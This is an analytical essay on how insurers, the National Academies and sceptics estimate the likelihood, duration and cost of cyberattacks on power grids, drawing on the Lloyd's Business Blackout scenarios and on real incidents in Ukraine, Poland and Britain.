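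The records are also an uneven sample. According to EIA's *Electrical Disturbances*, utilities must report an outage if, for example, it cuts off more than 50,000 customers for at least an hour. Reported disturbances rose from 76 in 2007 to 307 in 2011, and EIA was not sure that this reflected a longer-term trend. Estimating a return period from these records assumes a steady rate of outages, and the team also had to extrapolate from 13 years of data to 200 years.

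Even with all of this corrected, the frequency of storm outages would have no bearing on how often a capable group will decide to attack the grid, or on whether it will succeed. Lloyd's acknowledged that cyberattacks had little or no claims history from which to estimate a probability. It counted 15 suspected cyberattacks or related events on the US grid since 2000, which is too few to show how often a very large one would occur. The claim that the yearly chance is above 1 in 200 is therefore a judgement by the scenario's designers, which may be right but doesn't follow from their statistics.

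Lloyd's later gave similar odds to a much larger blackout. In *Business Blackout II*, part of Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios Scenario Specification* (2024), an attack on substations blacks out 36 states and Washington DC. Half the power returns after three days and all of it after three weeks. Lloyd's estimated the return period at 150 to 200 years. It defended each main assumption by comparing it with past outages, including the 2003 blackout, but showed no calculation of the return period from those assumptions.

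## How insurers model many losses from one infrastructure attack

Engineers studying a grid attack estimate which equipment would fail and how many people would lose power, while insurers estimate how many of their own policies would pay out, and how much. A two-day blackout affecting millions of people may cost insurers little if most policies start paying only after a week or more.

Most insured losses are independent. A house fire in Ohio doesn't make one in Texas more likely, so an insurer with a million homes can predict its yearly fire claims fairly well. But a blackout hits thousands of policyholders on the same day. Insurers call the total claims they could face from one such event their accumulation. They can learn little about it from past claims, so they model it separately from everyday losses, as the Cyber Industry Steering Group's *Multi-Client Targeted Attacks* explains. The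 EU's Solvency II rules also require European insurers to run stress tests, and Lloyd's offered *Business Blackout* as material for these.

### Fixed scenarios and catastrophe models

In a fixed scenario, the modellers describe one event in detail and the insurer adds up its claims. A probabilistic catastrophe model covers many events, in five steps:

1. Event set: the modellers list thousands of possible events and give each an annual rate.
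2. Footprint: for each event, they work out which places or companies it hits, and for how long.
3. Damage: they estimate what each policyholder in the footprint loses.
4. Policy terms: they subtract the part the policyholder bears, cap the rest at the policy's limit and drop any loss the policy excludes.
5. Loss curve: they add up the payouts for each event and combine the totals with the annual rates.

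If event i has an annual rate rᵢ and costs the insurer Lᵢ, then

rate of losses above x = Σ rᵢ, summed over every event with Lᵢ > x

The 1-in-200 loss is the value of x at which this sum is 0.005. A fixed scenario amounts to one entry in the event set without its rate, so an insurer can use it to estimate what one event would cost but not how often to expect it. In *Cyber risk modeling*, CyberCube, which sells cyber catastrophe models, recommended using both methods together.

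### Who would claim after Business Blackout

Business Blackout is a fixed scenario. Lloyd's put the insurance industry's loss at $21.4 billion in the standard version (S1), $40.0 billion in S2 and $71.1 billion in the most extreme version (X1). In billions of dollars, rounded, the claims are:

| Claimant and claim | S1 | S2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power companies: lost income while generators are out of service | 3.8 | 5.5 | 11.5 |
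| Power companies: damaged generators, response costs and fines | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Equipment and software suppliers that power companies sue | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Companies that lose power: interrupted business | 6.8 | 15.7 | 25.5 |
| Companies that lose power: liability | 3.1 | 6.2 | 12.5 |
| Companies that lose power: spoiled goods | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Companies elsewhere: interrupted supplies | 2.9 | 6.5 | 12.3 |
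| Companies elsewhere: shareholder lawsuits | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Households: spoiled food | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Organisers of cancelled events | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Repairing the generators, the only equipment the attackers set out to damage, accounts for about 3% of the S1 claims. The largest item, nearly a third of the total, goes to companies that lose business because their electricity supply failed. Standard business interruption cover doesn't pay for this unless the policyholder's own property is damaged, according to DAC Beachcroft's *Power outage risks will drive demand for business interruption cover extensions*. Companies can buy an extension for utility failures, and Lloyd's assumed that 95% of the roughly 40,000 largest facilities in the region had one.

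Some claims come from businesses outside the blackout area. Lloyd's gave the example of an electronics company in California that files a claim because its circuit-board supplier in Massachusetts has no power. An insurer with no customers in the 15 states could still face large claims, and may not know it unless its policies name the suppliers they cover.

*Business Blackout Appendix 1* (Lloyd's, 2015) explains how insurers can apply the scenario to their own policies. For the utility extension in S1, an insurer lists its policies in the blackout region and removes those that exclude cyberattacks or only cover failures close to the property. It then assumes that 3% of the remaining policyholders lose 30 days of business, 5% lose 24 days, 17% lose 15 days and the rest lose none. Finally, it applies each policy's terms.

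One of those terms, the waiting period before cover starts, matters enormously. Here is the result for all 38,000 facilities with the extension, at the $600,000 a day that Lloyd's assumed and without dropping any policies for exclusions:

| Waiting period | Days of business insurers pay for | Total payout |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 2,280 | $1.4 billion |
| 14 days | 43,700 | $26 billion |
| 7 days | 110,200 | $66 billion |

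The blackout is the same in every row, but the payout varies almost fiftyfold. Lloyd's described 28 days as typical and the shorter periods as less common, which fits its $6.8 billion estimate.

The daily loss per facility looks too high. Lloyd's counted more than 90,000 facilities of this size nationwide. At $600,000 a day each, they would produce nearly $20 trillion a year, more than the entire US economy did in 2015. The team may have used sales figures, whereas business interruption policies generally pay for lost profit and continuing costs. The interruptions also look too long. A quarter of the facilities lose at least 15 days of business, even though only a tenth of the region's people are still without power after 14 days and Lloyd's assumed that almost all large facilities had backup generators. Some businesses would stay shut after the power returned, but probably fewer than these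 figures imply.

### Insured loss and total loss

The S1 claims equal about 9% of the $243 billion that Lloyd's estimated the blackout would cost the US economy, and the X1 claims equal about 7% of the corresponding figure. These percentages aren't strictly shares of the same loss, because the economic cost is output lost over five years, while the claims include legal settlements, which move money from one company to another. The S1 claims equal 35% of the $60.9 billion that businesses, households and public bodies lose directly in that scenario.

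Early estimates for the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal show a similar gap between economic and insured losses. Clyde & Co's *Possible implications for insurers of the 28 April blackout* (2025) cites an estimated loss of €1.6 billion for Spanish business. Reinsurance News reported that the rating agency Morningstar DBRS expected insured losses in Spain of €100 million to €300 million, about 6% to 19% of that estimate. Most customers had power back within a day, before the waiting periods in many policies ended.

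### The British scenario

In January 2016 the Cambridge centre behind *Business Blackout* published a scenario for the United Kingdom, *Integrated Infrastructure* (Kelly, Leverett and colleagues, 2016). In it, a hostile state disables local substations in the south and east of the country in winter. Crews can restart a substation within hours, but the blackout continues because power keeps failing at one group of substations after another until engineers realise they are under attack and remove the cause from every site.

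In the mildest version, the attack affects 65 substations and 9 million customers over three weeks, and the power is off for half of that time. The estimated loss of economic output over five years is £49 billion. In the most extreme version, the attack affects 125 substations and more than 13 million customers, with rolling blackouts for 12 weeks, and the estimated five-year loss rises to £442 billion.

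The £442 billion figure therefore depends on engineers failing to clear the attack for nearly three months. It also depends heavily on how much businesses and consumers cut back after the power returns. Kelly and colleagues attributed much of the longer-term loss to these cutbacks, and put the losses to individual sectors of the economy at £85.5 billion in that version, less than a fifth of the total. Hackers caused the first blackout in Ukraine while the team was finishing its work. The team took this as a sign that such an attack might be technically possible, but still called one on the scale of its scenario improbable.

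### Exclusions shrink the claim, not the blackout

In 2015 many property policies did not mention cyberattacks, so it was unclear whether they would pay. Lloyd's assumed that insurers would successfully refuse some of the disputed claims in S1, and estimated that insurers would pay at least $5.5 billion more if they lost those disputes.

Insured losses depend on the cause of a blackout as much as its length. Lloyd's relied on the scenario's fires to trigger the utility extension, which covered outages that began with fire, lightning, explosion or an aircraft impact. If the attackers had switched equipment off without starting a fire, the same people could have lost power for just as long, but insurers might have owed little of the $6.8 billion.

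Insurers' losses also depend on who is blamed for the attack. Most policies exclude acts of war. In Business Blackout, investigators never prove who was responsible, but if they had traced the attack to a foreign government, insurers could have refused many more claims. If the US Treasury had certified the attack as terrorism, a federal programme would have reimbursed 85% of covered losses above each insurer's deductible.

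Insurers have since rewritten many policies. Lloyd's said in *Insurance industry impact* that since 2020 it had required every policy in its market to state whether it covers cyber losses. It also requires insurers to separate cyber war from standalone cyber policies. The 2015 breakdown is therefore a poor guide to what insurers would pay for the same blackout today.

Cyber policies often have a separate clause that excludes or limits losses from the failure of infrastructure such as utilities and telecoms. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re (2026) found these clauses inconsistent across the market and modelled how much their wording could affect insured losses. Global Reinsurance (2026) reported that without such clauses, a 1-in-50-year loss came to 76% of the industry's premiums. Under the broadest reading, it came to 61%, and 27% fewer events caused any loss. That reading also excluded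 failures of telecoms and financial infrastructure, so the 15-point difference doesn't reflect grid failures alone.

### Where grid failure appears in current models

Because cyber policies tend to exclude power failures, people who model cyber insurance have little reason to study them. *Triple threat* (Georgiou, 2024), a joint project of the insurer Beazley, the reinsurer Munich Re and the broker Gallagher Re, criticised existing scenarios for including events that policies probably exclude, such as a cloud outage caused by widespread power failure. It modelled malware instead, partly because insurers find it hard to limit malware losses through policy wording. Version 6 of CyberCube's commercial model, released in 2025, adds detail on cloud outages, ransomware and data-erasing malware (Insurtech Insights, *CyberCube Launches Portfolio Manager Version 6*).

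An earlier study by CyberCube and the broker Guy Carpenter included attacks on critical infrastructure among its 23 scenarios. Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* (2019) reported that the most expensive scenario was a long outage at a leading cloud provider, at $14.3 billion. The study estimated the 1-in-200-year insured loss at just over $16 billion, less than the insured loss in the mildest version of Business Blackout. But it covered cyber insurance, while most of the claims in Business Blackout fall on property and liability policies, so the two figures could differ even if both teams expected the same blackout.

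Lloyd's has modelled much larger economic losses, but not for a cyberattack on the grid. In its 2023 scenario for a systemic cyberattack on a payments system, Lloyd's estimated a global loss of $3.5 trillion. Allianz Commercial (2026) cites that figure alongside a 2025 Lloyd's estimate of $2.4 trillion for a solar storm, which can also disrupt power grids. The closest successor to Business Blackout is the 36-state blackout that Lloyd's included in its 2024 disaster scenarios.

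Some cyber models omit grid failure because the insurers who use them don't expect to pay for it. The omission doesn't indicate how likely grid failure is. Someone else would bear the loss, and Lockton Re (2025) examined whether governments and insurers should share the cost of extreme cyber events.

### Open assumptions and a short record

The best argument for these models is that modelers must put a number on every step, and others can then challenge those numbers. Georgiou and the project's other contributors wanted anyone to be able to run their model without special software. The argument is weaker for commercial models, because outsiders often cannot see fully how they work.

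Nobody has a history of large losses to fit the models to. Georgiou wrote that current data provide no objective way to assign a probability to the project's scenarios, and that the losses are highly sensitive to the chosen inputs. Estimates for extreme cyber events can vary tenfold depending on assumptions about factors such as recovery, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*. Gallagher Re tested five major models by changing details such as a policyholder's industry, and the results of some ranged from 55% lower to 35% higher, according to the cyber insurer Coalition. Coalition concluded that modellers do not agree on what a realistic extreme event looks like.

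When estimates agree, they may not be independent. All six members of the Business Blackout project team also co-wrote the British scenario, which has 14 authors. One of them, Andrew Coburn, was also a senior vice president at RMS, and Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the lens* (2024) lists Moody's RMS among the three leading commercial cyber models. The same Cambridge centre worked on the Lloyd's systemic scenarios. People who read each other's scenarios could easily arrive at similar numbers and all be wrong, though Georgiou found it "somewhat reassuring" that the project's losses were similar in size to the extreme losses in commercial models.

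Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, argued that the modelled losses are far out of line with experience. The 2003 blackout affected about 50 million people and cost less than $10 billion. The scenario in Business Blackout affects almost twice as many people and costs at least 24 times as much. Duration accounts for much of that gap. If everyone affected in 2003 lost power for one day, S1 has about seven times as many person-days without power. Its direct losses of $60.9 billion are a little over six times the 2003 cost. The rest of S1's $243 billion comes from the modelled aftermath, where Johansmeyer's objection is strongest.

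Johansmeyer also found that no cyber incident had caused more than $40 billion in economic damage, and that all the cyber catastrophes since 1998 totaled about $326 billion. That record is good evidence against frequent disasters on the scale of Business Blackout, but it is too short to distinguish a 1-in-50-year event from a 1-in-500-year one. The chance of seeing no such disaster in the 27 years from 1998 to 2024 would be 58% if the annual odds were 1 in 50, and 95% if they were 1 in 500.

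## The National Academies' case for planning without a forecast

Insurers need a probability to set a price, but the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, have argued since 2012 that the people who run and regulate the grid should prepare for very large blackouts without waiting for an estimate of how likely they are. Their committees judged that such blackouts could have many causes, and that nobody could reliably estimate the odds of the rarest and worst of these, especially deliberate attacks.

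### A terrorist attack on many sites

A committee of the National Research Council, then the Academies' research arm, completed *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* in 2007, but the report was not released until 2012. The committee wrote that the consequences of a large attack were serious enough that the nation had to protect its power supply, even if the probability of such an attack was quite low.

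The committee mostly had physical destruction in mind. It wrote that a systematic attack could cause blackouts "considerably more widespread and of much longer duration" than any before them. Its formal conclusion was more cautious, with an exception for the largest natural disasters. Restoration would be slow because attackers could damage equipment that is hard to replace. A combined physical and cyber attack could be especially serious, even more so if the attackers knew the power system in detail. But the committee expected hackers acting on their own to be individuals or small groups who wanted to test limits and win recognition.

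Relying on judgement rather than a model, the committee thought an attack could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps a few percent of a year's US output. The largest blackouts so far had cost nearly $10 billion, and the committee reasoned that a much bigger and longer one might cost tens of times as much. It also thought, again without a calculation, that hundreds or even thousands of people could die if a long blackout coincided with extreme heat or cold.

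The committee's figures for the 2003 blackout give a rough idea of how large a blackout would have to be to cost "hundreds of billions" of dollars. Customers went without about 920,000 megawatt-hours in 2003, at a cost of roughly $5 per kilowatt-hour. At the same rate, a $200 billion blackout would mean 40 terawatt-hours of undelivered electricity, more than 40 times as much as in 2003. That is slightly more than the amount Lloyd's calculated, at average demand, for the most extreme version of Business Blackout.

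The committee did cite one modelled case, by Greenberg and colleagues (2007), of a utility serving roughly half of New Jersey. In the worst version, the utility loses 95% of its power on the first day and does not restore the last 10% until the end of the second month. New Jersey's output falls by 3.4% that year, or about $13 billion, and rebounds by 2% the next. The researchers assumed the outage and calculated only its economic effects, so their study is not evidence that an attack could cause one. But if an outage that bad in half a state reduces the state's output by 3.4%, a 3.4% loss of national output would require similar outages across about half the country.

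### Comparing the causes

In 2017 the National Academies widened the question from terrorism to anything that could cause a large-area, long-duration outage. A committee plotted 1,002 outages on the US bulk power system between 1984 and 2015, and found that large ones were much more common than the frequency of small ones would suggest. A planner who extrapolates from ordinary outages will therefore underestimate how often large ones happen. The plot offers little evidence about attacks, though, because none had caused a major US outage.

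The committee then compared 13 causes by how much warning operators would get and how long recovery might take. Five of them show the range:

| Cause | Warning | What fails | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | None, or a few seconds with instruments | Poles, towers, substations and sometimes generators | Weeks or months after the loss of key equipment |
| Physical attack | Little or none | Large transformers and other equipment that is hard to replace | Days or weeks, possibly months |
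| Cyberattack | Little or none | Often only monitoring and control | Unclear |
| Solar storm | From 30 minutes to 3 days | Transformers, satellites | Up to 9 hours in Québec in 1989 |
| Hurricane | Several days | Lines and substations, through wind and flooding | Flooding can delay the start of repairs by weeks |

Warning time determines which preparations are possible. Before a hurricane, a utility can bring in repair crews and check its stocks of spare parts. An attack may leave no time for this, so the utility would have to rely on preparations it made months or years earlier.

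This comparison is expert judgement. The committee charted the causes to give "some indication" of warning and recovery times, and drew lines to show how much each could vary. The chart does not show how likely each cause is. For solar storms, the National Academies could cite a Lloyd's estimate that one as strong as Québec's happens about every 50 years, but they had no comparable estimate for a cyberattack.

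The committee also sorted outages by what still works afterwards:

- A hurricane or earthquake can damage power equipment, control systems and supporting services all at once.
- A cyberattack may leave the power equipment intact but deprive operators of the ability to monitor and control it.
- A physical attack on transformers can do the reverse, destroying equipment while the control systems keep working.
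- A coordinated cyber and physical attack can do both.
- A failure of gas pipelines or communications can disrupt a grid whose own equipment is undamaged.

### What the 2017 committee said about cyberattacks

The committee found that some physical attacks could disrupt the grid "for weeks or months". It found that cyberattacks could cause major disruptions, but gave no duration. It wrote that many cyberattacks would do no serious physical damage, although sophisticated attackers might be able to cause such damage, and that restoration time would depend on the attack.

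A cyberattack that causes no physical damage could still slow a restart. If intruders tamper with the software in a protective relay, for example, the utility may have to replace the relay or return it to the manufacturer. The intruders may also have had a long time to prepare. Those who cut the power in Ukraine in 2015 had been inside the power companies' networks for nine months.

The committee based these findings on past events and its members' expertise, and did not present a simulation of an attack. The findings support the claim that hackers could cause a serious blackout, but not that hackers alone could cause one lasting months.

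### What the 2021 report added

The National Academies' *The Future of Electric Power in the United States* (2021) called "How secure is the grid?" a critically important question but concluded that no existing model or data could answer it. Audits of compliance with the industry's mandatory cybersecurity standards had found fewer serious violations over the previous decade. But those standards cover only the bulk power system, and a company that complies with all of them can still have a weakness that an attacker could find. The grid's security also depends on gas suppliers, communications companies and equipment vendors, and nobody had a full list of them.

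The committee wanted simulation tools that cover both the power equipment and the computers that control it. A single model of a very large grid would be impractical, so the National Academies recommended that the Department of Energy support a family of smaller tools that work together. The committee also recommended large field experiments, because simulation has limits. Better tools could show how far the effects of a given intrusion would spread, but not how likely anyone is to attempt it. The grid is also changing, and according to E&E News' *National Academies offers stark warnings for shifting grid*, the committee's 15 members could not describe how it will evolve.

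The committee recommended designing control systems on the assumption that some cyberattacks will succeed. Such a system would detect an intrusion, keep the most important functions running and then restore the rest. The National Academies found that standards and spending still focused mainly on keeping intruders out, which left utilities ill-equipped to deal with those who got in. They also warned that a system built from secure parts may not itself be secure. For example, two well-protected devices from different manufacturers may need custom software to communicate, and that software may be vulnerable.

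The committee counted the variety of control systems in use as an unintended protection, much as Lloyd's did when it assumed that only a tenth of generators would be vulnerable to the same attack. But variety also makes recovery harder. After a storm, line crews from other utilities can help with repairs because much of the equipment is standard. Utilities' computer systems vary much more, so outside specialists may need time to learn them.

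The committee did not model a blackout in its discussion of cyberattacks, and two official assessments it quoted suggest very different levels of disruption. A 2017 Defense Science Board task force wrote that countries such as Iran and North Korea had a growing potential to carry out "catastrophic attacks" on US infrastructure. The US intelligence community assessed in 2019 that China could cause localised, temporary disruption, such as stopping a gas pipeline for days or weeks. Some of the difference arises because the task force was describing a potential, while the intelligence community was describing what China could already do.

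### The recommendations and what became of them

Several of the main recommendations from 2017 concern recovery more than prevention. The National Academies called for more regional exercises that simulate attacks and accidents and include water, gas and communications companies. They wanted the government to build tens of transportable transformers for emergencies; an earlier federal programme had produced three. They also asked officials to find out how much backup power the country would need in a long blackout, and whether suppliers would be able to fulfil their contracts for generators and fuel.

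The committee also addressed the lack of a forecast, recommending that the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security set up a "visioning" process to imagine how large blackouts might happen and what effects they would have. It suggested giving the job to two small groups working independently, because people find it hard to imagine things that have never happened. It thought identifying where the groups disagreed could be more useful than a consensus. Federal regulators would then assess what the grid needed and, if necessary, require it.

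In July 2017, C4ISRNET's *Report goes in depth on power grid cyber vulnerabilities* (2017) predicted many more reports like this one and "minimal concrete action". Four years later, the National Academies found that "a number of" the recommendations from 2012 and 2017 had not been implemented, without giving a count. Their description of the industry suggests a mixed record:

| Recommendation in 2017 | Situation in 2021 |
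|---|---|
| Hold more large joint exercises | More than 7,000 people from over 500 organisations had joined a 2019 exercise, a record |
| Build emergency transformers | The industry had increased its own reserves of high-voltage transformers |
| Agree on a way to measure resilience | No standard measure existed |
| Improve detection of cyberattacks and recovery from them | Standards and spending still favoured prevention |
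| Work out who pays for upgrades | Unresolved for major state-sponsored attacks, so the committee asked Congress to find a solution |

The 2019 exercise was the fifth in its series, so it cannot be credited entirely to the 2017 committee. Some of the gaps in the table may have closed by 2026. The most important gap is probably the lack of a resilience measure, because without one a utility cannot show what its spending has achieved.

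### How much to spend

One objection to planning without probabilities is that it gives no guide to how much to spend on preparation. Suppose a programme costs $500 million a year and would halve the damage from a $200 billion blackout. If the chance of that blackout is 1 in 100 each year, the programme prevents an average of $1 billion of damage a year, twice what it costs. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it prevents an average of $100 million a year, a fifth of what it costs. The programme breaks even at 1 in 200. Lloyd's said its scenario was more likely than that, but the outage statistics it used cannot support the claim.

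The Academies' partial answer is that planners should look for measures that help against many hazards. Backup power for hospitals is useful whether a storm or a hacker causes the blackout. The Academies noted that a high percentage of New York City's hospital generators failed during Superstorm Sandy in 2012. Storms are frequent enough to provide usable statistics, so a city can estimate whether a generator is worth buying for storms alone. If it is, the city can buy it without knowing the odds of an attack.

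Planning without a forecast works less well for measures aimed at one cause. A flood barrier around a transformer does nothing against a cyberattack, and can make repairs harder by keeping heavy machinery out. Spare transformers are little help if the attackers have damaged only the control systems, and software that detects intruders is no use in a hurricane. The National Academies wrote that, apart from a few general strategies, no single approach would suit every kind of outage. The measures that are useful across different causes mostly help people cope with a blackout and recover from it. Much of the spending to stop a cyberattack has to be justified by the threat of cyberattacks, and the lack of a probability for such an attack matters most for that spending.

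The committee largely conceded the point for that spending. The National Academies wrote that utilities could, in principle, spend an infinite amount on strengthening the grid. Decision-makers will have to use rules of thumb until someone develops a good measure of resilience, and the National Academies called how much resilience to buy "a collective social judgment". They did not want to leave that judgment to utilities, because a company that prevents a regional blackout pays the whole cost while most of the benefit goes to others.

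The National Research Council's 2012 committee had worried about the opposite mistake, that NERC's plan to weigh costs against benefits when writing reliability standards would leave too little protection against extreme risks that nobody could quantify. The 2017 committee also expected everyday pressures on budgets and attention to crowd out preparation for rare disasters. It advised officials to have plans ready for the aftermath of the next major blackout, when political support would be easier to find.

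## The case that a cyberattack would cause only small, short outages

Sceptics base their case on past cyberattacks, which have caused only small outages. The largest known outage from a cyberattack left about 225,000 customers in Ukraine without power for a few hours in 2015. The National Academies, by contrast, asked planners to imagine blackouts that have never happened.

| Attack | Sites reached | Customers who lost power | Duration | How service returned |
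|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | More than 50 substations at three companies | About 225,000 | 1 to 6 hours | Crews worked the switches by hand |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | One transmission substation near Kyiv | Part of the city | About an hour | Crews worked the switches by hand |
| Ukraine, April 2022 | Unclear; early reports of nine substations proved wrong | None | No outage | Not needed |
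| Poland, December 2025 | At least 30 wind and solar farms and two heat and power plants | None | One turbine stopped briefly | Operators reset the controllers and reloaded backups |
| Britain, July 2026 | One small generator | None | Generator off for four days | Not public |

The list may not be complete. The security company Mandiant reported that hackers caused another outage in Ukraine in October 2022, during a wave of Russian missile strikes, but did not say how many customers lost power.

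### What happened in each attack

The official US account of the 2015 attack, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, is based on interviews by a team from several agencies at six Ukrainian organisations. Hackers struck three regional distribution companies within 30 minutes of each other. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from a US programme on the security of energy control systems, reports that the attack affected more than 50 substations across the three companies. At one company, 30 substations were off for three hours, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). The outages as a whole lasted one to six hours, according to the course notes OT Security Notes (2026).

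The attackers also wiped computers and disabled equipment at the substations, which CISA judged to be an attempt to slow restoration. The companies restored power anyway by switching to manual operation, though they were still working under constraints two months later. SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American power industry's centre for sharing threat information, rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low.

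At two or three people per customer, the attack cut off roughly 450,000 to 675,000 people. Even if all of them had been without power for six hours, the total would be less than 170,000 person-days. The mildest version of the scenario in Business Blackout has 350 million person-days, about 2,000 times as many.

Ten years later, on a day of cold and snowstorms, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer security teams, compared the attacks to arson. The farms lost contact with the companies that run the local grids but kept generating electricity. Security software blocked the attack on the heating plant.

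The attackers got further at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people, where they stopped a steam turbine at about 7 a.m. Operators began the recovery half an hour later, while the attackers were still in the network, and no customer lost heat or electricity, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

Less is public about the British case. Newspapers reported that hackers linked to Iran had forced a generator offline for four days in July 2026. The government did not say who was responsible, or when and where the attack happened. According to *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran cyber attack targets small power generator*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, energy minister Michael Shanks called the generator "tiny" and said that "nobody lost power". Zorz (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant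 offline for days*, quoted a former adviser to the British intelligence agency GCHQ who thought four days might be quite a quick recovery, depending on the scale of the attack.

### Eight cases among 873

Johansmeyer, who uses the cost of past disasters to dispute the Lloyd's losses, also looked at what hackers have attempted. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists 873 cyber operations between 2005 and 2023, most of them espionage. Johansmeyer found only eight in which attackers destroyed data or sabotaged energy infrastructure, including attacks on nuclear facilities that may have been connected to weapons programmes.

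The eight cases are more informative about blackout size than the 873. A spy who copies a utility's files isn't trying to cause a blackout, so the operation doesn't show how large a blackout would be if someone did try. The ratio of eight to 873 is evidence that states seldom sabotage energy sites, but it doesn't show how large an outage sabotage could cause.

The count of attacks is probably too low. Staff at the smaller Polish plant first blamed the stoppage on maintenance contractors, and CERT Polska investigated it as a possible attack only because it knew of similar events. But an attack that people can mistake for a contractor's error is small, so if the list is missing attacks of this kind, the full record would give even more support to the sceptics' view that cyberattacks cause only small outages.

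### Reversible damage

Johansmeyer expects short outages mainly because of reversibility, meaning how easily and quickly people can undo the damage. Someone can close a switch that a hacker has opened, and a technician can reload a wiped computer from a backup. Crews in Ukraine and Poland recovered in these ways within hours, although the attackers had tried to slow them down. Johansmeyer thinks a cyberattack is unlikely to keep the power off for a week or more, as some hurricanes do.

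In Ukraine the attackers damaged communication devices at substations beyond repair, and SecurityWeek reported permanent damage to some industrial control devices in Poland. But a utility can work without such devices for a time, as the Ukrainian companies did, and can replace them far more easily than it could a large transformer.

A bigger doubt is whether recovery would be as quick after a larger attack. The 2015 attackers hit local distribution companies. The high-voltage grid that supplies those companies still had power, so crews only had to reconnect customers to it. *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, notes that operators had to do this manually on site. Three companies did it at about 50 substations in an afternoon and evening. After a cascade across a region, operators might have needed a black start first.

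The malware in the failed attack of April 2022 was designed to hinder restoration, and the attack could have cut off 2 million people, according to Johansmeyer. That would be at least three times as many as lost power in 2015.

### A chain with many links

To cause a very large blackout, attackers have to get into many networks, stay hidden, learn how the equipment works, act at all the sites within a short time, get past the protective systems and then keep operators from restoring power. Johansmeyer called this chain of steps fragile. The article also argues that the riots some people expect after such a blackout are unlikely.

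A long chain of steps helps the defenders. If a hypothetical attack has six independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, the whole attack works about 12% of the time. In practice, the steps aren't independent. A team skilled enough to get through the first three is more likely than average to get through the rest, and the same method may work at every site that uses the same software. Attackers can also try again. With a 12% chance each time, five independent attempts would give them a nearly even chance of at least one success.

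The Polish attack is mixed evidence on this point. The attackers damaged equipment at more than 30 sites in one day, over three times the number of substations in the FERC scenario, so some groups can reach many sites at once. But most of the sites were small. CERT Polska judged that the attackers might have been able to interrupt generation at the wind and solar farms, and that losing all 30 would still not have destabilised the Polish grid. The defences held at the one large plant the attackers targeted.

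Johansmeyer thought defenders had to stay vigilant. More than 90% of the losses from cyber catastrophes since 1998 came in the first 11 years of that period, and Johansmeyer attributed the decline partly to improved security. On that view, outages will stay small only if defenders keep up with attackers.

### Fear of retaliation

Some governments could probably cause more damage than they have. Lloyd's thought that fear of American retaliation would restrain them, which gives sceptics a reason to expect small outages even from capable attackers. A state that blacks out tens of millions of people, some of whom would die, risks a war rather than the protest or sanctions that might follow from shutting down one small generator.

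This restraint weakens once a war has started, but by then the attacker has other weapons. Russian missile strikes in November 2022 left 4.5 million Ukrainians without power, seven months after the failed cyberattack, which cut off nobody. Johansmeyer took this as evidence that states bent on doing serious harm will choose bombs. The argument is convincing for Ukraine, which is within easy reach of Russian missiles, but less so for the United States. Few countries could bomb American power stations, and a country that couldn't might see hacking as its best option.

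To retaliate, a country must also identify the attacker. Ukrainian officials blamed Russia soon after the 2015 attack, but CISA did not attribute the attack to Russia in its alert until July 2021. Investigators would work faster and have more funding after a blackout of a whole region, so an attacker could not count on staying anonymous for years.

Deterrence can only make a large attack less likely. It doesn't limit the size of the blackout if a government attacks anyway, and it doesn't restrain groups that have little to lose. Lloyd's discounted those groups mainly because they lacked the resources, but that assumption would be weaker if AI makes it practical to attack many small facilities in parallel, as the Center for AI Safety argued.

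### Replies to the sceptics

One reply is that a few small cases are weak evidence about rare, very large ones. If 30% of destructive attacks on energy sites caused a major blackout, the chance of seeing none in eight attacks would be about 6%, so Johansmeyer's eight cases are fairly good evidence against a share that high. If the share were 10%, the chance would be 43%, so seeing none would be unsurprising. Some of the eight attacks were also not aimed at a power grid, which makes the relevant sample even smaller.

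Johansmeyer accepted that a lack of precedent does not rule out something worse, but wanted strong justification for any forecast of unprecedented damage. It is reasonable to ask that of Business Blackout. However, precedent is a poor guide to a threat that is still developing. In 2014, no cyberattack was publicly known to have caused a power outage, so anyone relying on the record would not have predicted the one in Ukraine a year later. New cases will only slowly show how far precedent can be trusted. Investigators can learn faster from failed attacks, by finding out what stopped each one and whether it would stop the next.

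Another reply is that the attackers were holding back. CCDCOE thought the hackers in 2015 most likely wanted to test what they could do against Ukraine's energy infrastructure. They may have, but they also tried to prolong the outage, which suggests they wanted more than a test. Restraint is an even weaker explanation for the later attacks. In April 2022 Russia was already at war with Ukraine and had little reason to spare its grid, and the attackers in Poland set out to destroy equipment in the middle of winter.

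Investigators can test this second reply in each case by comparing what the attackers did with what their access would have allowed. The case of the Polish wind and solar farms supports the sceptics, because even the worst use of the attackers' access there would have left the national grid stable.

The reply that is hardest to test concerns access that attackers have gained but not yet used, because it leaves no outage to count. CyOTE traced the groundwork for the 2015 attack to May 2014, 19 months before the outage. At the large Polish heating plant, CERT Polska found signs of an intruder from March 2025, nine months before the attack, though it could not confirm that the same group was responsible for both. US agencies warned in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of American infrastructure companies, including energy companies, and had kept access to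 some networks for at least five years.

Access to a company's office computers doesn't by itself give an attacker control of its substations, so the number of known intrusions is a poor measure of how much power an attacker could cut. A utility that searches its network and finds no intruders can't be sure there are none. But it can still test the sceptics' claim about recovery by holding drills with the control systems switched off, to measure how many substations its crews can run by hand and for how long.

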